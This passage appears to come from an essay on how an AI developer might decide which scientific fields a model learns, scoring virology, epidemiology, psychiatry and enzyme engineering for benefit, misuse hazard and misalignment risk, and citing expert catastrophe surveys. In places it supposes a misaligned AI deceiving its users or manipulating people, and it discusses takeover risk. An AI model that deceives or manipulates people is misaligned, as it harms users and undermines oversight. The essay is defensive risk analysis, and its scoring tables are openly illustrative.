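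Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider what happens as developers gain more control over a system's goals. Better alignment can then lower the risk of misalignment but directly raise the risk of misuse. The company faces a different kind of trade-off because it is choosing what its system will know, and leaving out psychiatry doesn't make virology any more useful to an attacker. It could reduce both risks by leaving out both fields, and the main drawback would be lost research.

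The two choices are most alike on agency, meaning how far a system pursues its own goals over time. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that a less agentic system is less likely to seek power but also can't resist misuse, since it has no aims that would lead it to refuse. A biological model with no knowledge of people is in much the same position, because it is poor at manipulating them but will design whatever anyone asks for.

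Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention independent risk assessments before release and clearer liability for harm as measures that should reduce both risks, or at least not reduce one by increasing the other. They also think misuse depends more on social conditions than a sudden AI takeover does, because laws and monitoring can restrain people but might not restrain a system more powerful than the institutions around it.

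Progress on alignment would also change which fields the company should worry about most. If its methods for controlling the AI's goals became very reliable, it would have less to fear from an AI that understands people. But knowledge of virology would remain just as useful to an attacker, who would also have a more dependable assistant.

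## Rules for deciding which fields to include

A company that has scored each field for benefit and for both risks still needs a way to turn the scores into a decision. The simplest is to start with the benefit and subtract something for each risk. The company includes a field if

B − m(1 − a)H − pE > 0

where B is the field's benefit, H its biosecurity hazard and E its psychological entanglement, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The weights m and p say how much the company cares about misuse and misalignment, and a is the share of misuse risk that access control removes. The term for misalignment has no such discount, because vetting the users doesn't stop a system from deceiving them.

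The table applies the rule to four fields without access control (a = 0). All the scores are invented. Unlike the ranks in the ten-field table, they are meant to show how large each benefit or risk is.

| Field | B, H, E | Mainly misuse (m = 1, p = 0.2) | Mainly misalignment (m = 0.2, p = 1) | Both (m = 1, p = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 8, 9, 2 | −1.4 | 4.2 | −3.0 |
| Enzyme engineering | 5, 2, 1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
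| Epidemiology | 6, 5, 7 | −0.4 | −2.0 | −6.0 |
| Psychiatry | 6, 1, 10 | 3.0 | −4.2 | −5.0 |

A company that mainly fears misuse would include enzymes and psychiatry. If it mainly fears misalignment, it would include enzymes and virology, and if it gives both fears full weight, it would include only enzymes. Enzymes are included in all three cases, so the company can include them without deciding how much weight to give each fear.

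Epidemiology fails in all three. But if the company cared less about both risks and set m and p to 0.4, epidemiology would score 1.2 and all four fields would pass.

Access control changes the result for virology. With m and p both at 1, virology breaks even at a = 1/3 and scores 4.2 at a = 0.8. Vetting shuts out some honest users, but at a = 0.8 virology could lose just over half of its benefit and still pass. Epidemiology and psychiatry would fail even if access control removed all the misuse risk, because their entanglement alone outweighs their benefit.

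The company shouldn't assume that a vetting scheme that rejects 80% of malicious applicants gives it a = 0.8. The applicants who get through may be the most skilled and could account for most of the danger.

### What the weights mean

The weights are meaningful only relative to the scoring scale. If the company halved every hazard score and doubled m, all the results would stay the same, so it can't set m by asking how bad misuse is in general.

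The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* recommends swing weighting, which also considers the gap between the best and worst options on each criterion. Here hazard runs from 1 for psychiatry to 9 for virology. Setting m at 1 means the company would give up eight points of benefit, all that virology offers, to avoid that increase in hazard. If that sounds like too much, m should be lower.

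Working backwards from the decision may be easier. With p at 1 and no access control, virology passes if m is below about 0.67, so the company only needs to judge whether the weight is below that figure.

### A cost for dangerous combinations

The basic rule applies to each field separately, but in a misaligned system, knowledge of pathogens and knowledge of people make each other more dangerous. The company can account for this by subtracting k × H × E for each model it builds, where H and E are the highest scores among that model's fields and k sets how much the combination matters. Access control doesn't reduce this penalty, because the concern is what the system itself might do.

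A single model that learns virology and psychiatry has a hazard of 9 and an entanglement of 10, so its penalty is 90k. Two separate models have penalties of 18k for virology and 10k for psychiatry, or 28k together.

Suppose m and p are both 0.4 and k is 0.1. Virology then scores 3.6 and psychiatry 1.6 before this penalty. The single model scores 5.2 − 9 = −3.8 and the two separate models score 5.2 − 2.8 = 2.4, so the company could offer both subjects, but only in separate models.

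Putting fields in separate models helps much less with epidemiology, because it already combines the two risks. Virology and epidemiology cost 63k in one model and 53k in two. Adding enzymes to a virology model adds no cost, because virology already scores higher than enzymes on both risks.

This works only if the models stay separate. If the company connects both to one agent, the combined system again has the highest hazard and the highest entanglement, and the cost returns to 90k. The same happens if a customer connects the virology model to a general agent that already understands people. Separation also fails if developers train one model on the other's answers.

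A company that sells its models can't be sure what customers will connect them to. If there is a 50% chance that someone joins the two models, the expected cost is 59k, halfway between 28k and 90k. With the numbers above, building both is worthwhile only if that chance is below about 39%.

### Other rules for the same four fields

Some people would object to trading a pandemic against any amount of benefit. They could set a hard limit on hazard first and weigh only the remaining fields. With a limit of 6, virology is excluded whatever its benefit. If p is 0.2, the other three pass, including epidemiology, which narrowly failed under the original rule. If p is 1, only enzymes pass.

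Epidemiology is included because the rule ignores any hazard below the limit. A hazard score of 6 doesn't count against a field, while a score of 7 excludes it even if including it would save millions of lives. This spares the company from choosing m and prevents a manager who badly wants virology from justifying it by finding a few more points of benefit. The manager could still argue that the limit should apply after access control rather than before, since removing 80% of virology's hazard would lower its score to 1.8.

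A company more worried about misalignment could set the limit on entanglement instead. A limit of 6 removes epidemiology and psychiatry. Virology then fails at m = 1 but passes easily at m = 0.2.

Another approach avoids weights by discarding any option that is worse than another on every count. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* includes such a check among its early steps. This rule removes none of the four fields, because virology has the highest benefit, psychiatry the lowest hazard and enzymes the lowest entanglement, and epidemiology beats each of the others on at least one count.

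A field that failed this check might still be worth including, because the company can include it alongside a better one. The check makes more sense for whole packages of fields, of which there are 16 here, including the empty one. If a package's benefit is the sum of its fields' benefits, and its hazard and entanglement are the highest among its fields, the company can discard seven packages that are no better than some other package on any count and worse on at least one. It can discard virology alone, for example, because adding enzymes raises the benefit without raising hazard or entanglement. The company still has nine packages to choose from, and only the empty one and psychiatry alone leave out enzymes.

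A company that can't agree on weights could instead choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between an option's score under one set of weights and the best score any option gets under the same weights. The table uses the three sets of weights from the start of this section and leaves out access control and the penalty for combinations.

| Fields included | Regret if mainly misuse matters | Regret if mainly misalignment matters | Regret if both matter | Largest regret |
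|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzymes | 3.0 | 4.2 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Virology and enzymes | 4.4 | 0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Enzymes and psychiatry | 0 | 8.4 | 5.0 | 8.4 |
| Virology, enzymes and psychiatry | 1.4 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Enzymes alone have the smallest maximum regret, but by a narrow margin. The result also depends on which sets of weights the company considers. Without the "both" column, the last row's maximum regret would also be 4.2, so the most cautious package in the table would tie with the boldest.

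Regret has an odder weakness, because adding an option nobody would choose can change the winner. Suppose someone proposes a new package that would score 8.8 if mainly misalignment matters, one point more than the best existing choice, but −10 if mainly misuse matters. Its largest regret is at least 15.8, so the company rejects it. Considering it still raises the largest regret for enzymes alone to 5.2, while the figure for virology and enzymes stays at 4.4. The company would then add virology because of a proposal it had rejected. I would use regret to find out which mistakes are serious, but not to make the final choice.

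### What experts estimate

Experts' estimates of how likely each kind of catastrophe is would be a convenient source for m and p. Such estimates go back at least to 2008, when *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported an informal poll at a conference in Oxford. Participants estimated the chance of various disasters before 2100, and these were the median answers.

| Outcome before 2100 | Superintelligent AI | Single biggest engineered pandemic |
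|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million dead | 10% | 30% |
| At least 1 billion dead | 5% | 10% |
| Human extinction | 5% | 2% |

Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat their survey results with caution, and the results are now mainly of historical interest. But they still show that which risk should get more weight depends on how bad an outcome the company has in mind. Participants thought an engineered pandemic was three times as likely as AI to kill a million people, but less than half as likely to kill everyone.

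In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the median biological risk expert gave a 1% chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.01%. Their estimates were proportionally closer for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, at 3% and 0.8%. The expert figures come from only seven biological risk experts who completed the final survey.

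The newest estimates for AI come from a panel that answered in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's estimate of the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The estimate is 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

A larger study used a lower threshold for catastrophe and found much higher probabilities. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's answers and reasons between rounds. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. The experts estimated a 21% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks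 would cause a catastrophe by 2030 without new safeguards, and a 12% chance with practical, cost-effective ones. For misaligned AI, the estimates were 17% and 9%.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate for 2028 was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but o3 had already done so by April 2025.

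*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* comes closest to what the company needs, because it estimates how much harm AI adds. It suggests that AI might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would add 12,000 expected deaths a year. That implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Outside reviewers' median estimates were similar, though all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

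### Why these estimates cannot serve as weights

The company needs to know how much its own decision changes the risk, which it can't learn from even a perfect estimate of total risk. AI as a whole might add thousands of expected deaths a year, while one more virology model adds very few when several already exist. But a model from a company with unusually good data might add many.

A probability also doesn't determine how many points of benefit the company should give up to avoid one point of hazard. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which scores the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, notes a similar limit in its own scores. They have no calibrated link to a probability, and creating one would require an explicit model and supporting evidence.

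The estimates also cover different periods and levels of harm. A constant yearly risk of 1.5% adds up to about 14% over ten years, so the company can't compare it directly with a risk by 2100. The threshold for harm matters even more. In the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The figure for the death of a tenth of humanity by the same year was 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress.

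The categories also don't match the division between misuse and misalignment. Saeri and colleagues' category for dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, covers harm from both malicious people and misaligned systems. They acknowledge that it overlaps with weapons and cyberattacks. If the company added the two figures, it would count some disasters twice.

The company could also count the benefit of access control twice. Williams notes that the 2022 tournament asked for all-things-considered forecasts, so participants had to guess which policies governments would adopt. If the company took m from such a forecast, m may already reflect access control, and multiplying it by (1 − a) would subtract the benefit again.

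Forecasts with and without safeguards are more useful. The 46 experts thought the yearly risk of an epidemic would be 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They thought it would fall to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from getting around safeguards and the law required DNA companies to screen customers and orders. The baseline is 0.3%, so these measures would remove about 89% of the added risk. But much of the reduction may come from DNA screening, which an AI company doesn't control, so *a* may be lower than 0.89.

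Which fields to include also depends on whose risk estimates we believe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares a 2023 survey of AI researchers with the audience at a Harvard event. The researchers' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI was 5%, while the audience's was around 50%. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and the questions weren't identical, but a tenfold difference in estimated risk would still change most decisions.

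The biological experts' estimate of extinction risk is a hundred times the superforecasters'. If the company set m at 1 to match the experts, virology would score −3 with p at 1 and no access control. Lowering m to 0.01 to match the superforecasters would raise that score to 5.91.

Past accuracy doesn't settle who is right about long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between forecasters' beliefs about that risk and their accuracy on 38 short-term questions from the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that the wording of a question can change experts'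 answers substantially.

The estimates give the company a reason not to set either weight at zero. They are also a reason to test a wide range of weights, since informed people disagree by a factor of ten or more.

### Invented scores and false precision

A fair criticism of scoring is that a formula makes guesses look like measurements. A hazard score of 9 for virology is a guess, and a company that wants to include virology could score it 5 instead.

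One response is to check which results hold if the scores are wrong. If every score could be off by one point in either direction, with m and p at 1 and no access control, virology reaches zero at best, and epidemiology and psychiatry stay negative. Enzymes, which looked safe, could fall to −1. In this example, the company can be more confident about the fields it leaves out than about the one it keeps.

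Saeri and colleagues have the same difficulty even with much better data. They warn that small changes to how they define each level of harm could move some risks across the 10% threshold in their main results.

The scale itself is a deeper problem. The rule treats a rise in hazard from 1 to 2 as being as bad as a rise from 8 to 9. But harms range from a few deaths to billions, so people who score them may think in multiples. If each point meant ten times as much expected harm, virology at 9 would be ten million times as hazardous as enzymes at 2, but would count as only 4.5 times as hazardous under the rule. Before using the formula, the company would have to agree on what a point means, and it might find that a hard limit on the top few scores is more honest.

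Unscored judgement is no better. A committee that debates virology without scores also uses weights, but nobody can see them. With written scores, an outsider can at least say which number looks wrong. The Government Analysis Function describes this kind of analysis as a tool to help decision makers, which seems like the right role for it.

### People who did not choose the risk

The rule subtracts harm from benefit as if both went to the same people. The company gets the revenue and its customers get a useful tool, but a pandemic could kill people who got neither.

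This affects the weights a company is likely to choose. Suppose m and p should both be 1 if everyone's interests count, but the company would bear only a tenth of any harm. A selfish company would set both to 0.1, and all four fields would pass comfortably, with scores from 4.7 to 6.9. If both weights were 1, only enzymes would pass.

Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues see a similar mismatch across AI. They rated users and the general public as most vulnerable, and gave developers of general-purpose AI and governments the most responsibility for prevention. In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, says that the public has limited power to reduce these harms, while competition gives laboratories and governments little incentive to slow down. Saeri and colleagues suggest measures such as liability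 and compulsory insurance to make those who create the risk pay more of its cost. That would push a selfish company's weights closer to the public's, though no insurer could pay for a global pandemic.

The objection also applies to leaving fields out. People who die in a natural outbreak because a vaccine came late didn't choose that risk either. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters thought a natural pathogen was slightly more likely (1%) than an engineered one (0.8%) to kill a tenth of humanity, though the biological experts disagreed. So the company can't avoid imposing risks on strangers by excluding virology. It can let people outside the company help set the weights, and it should be especially reluctant to accept a small chance of enormous harm on other people's behalf.

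### Weights that change as systems improve

Any set of weights will go out of date. The 2026 panel put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. A company that set its weights for a modest research assistant shouldn't keep them for a system that outperforms the company's best scientists.

The scores change too. If MIRI is right that a medical AI can't stay narrow as it improves, a virology model's entanglement could rise without any new data about people. With m and p at 1 and access control at 0.8, virology scores 4.2. If its entanglement rose from 2 to 7, its score would fall to −0.8, and it would pass only if access control removed more than about 89% of the misuse risk.

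More capable systems also bring larger benefits, so greater capability doesn't always count against including a field. If benefit, hazard and entanglement all doubled, the basic rule would give the same decisions. But the penalty for combinations would quadruple, because it multiplies the two risks. The separate virology and psychiatry models that together scored 2.4 would then score 10.4 − 11.2 = −0.8, so keeping them apart would no longer be enough to justify including both.

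Better alignment would justify a lower p, but the company should also reconsider m. If Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are right that many current alignment methods make misuse easier, the company may have to raise it.

The company should score the fields again before it trains each new model and when it connects an old model to new tools. It should be slower to add a field than to leave one out, because it can train a later model on virology if the case for doing so improves, but it can't take back a published model that knows virology.
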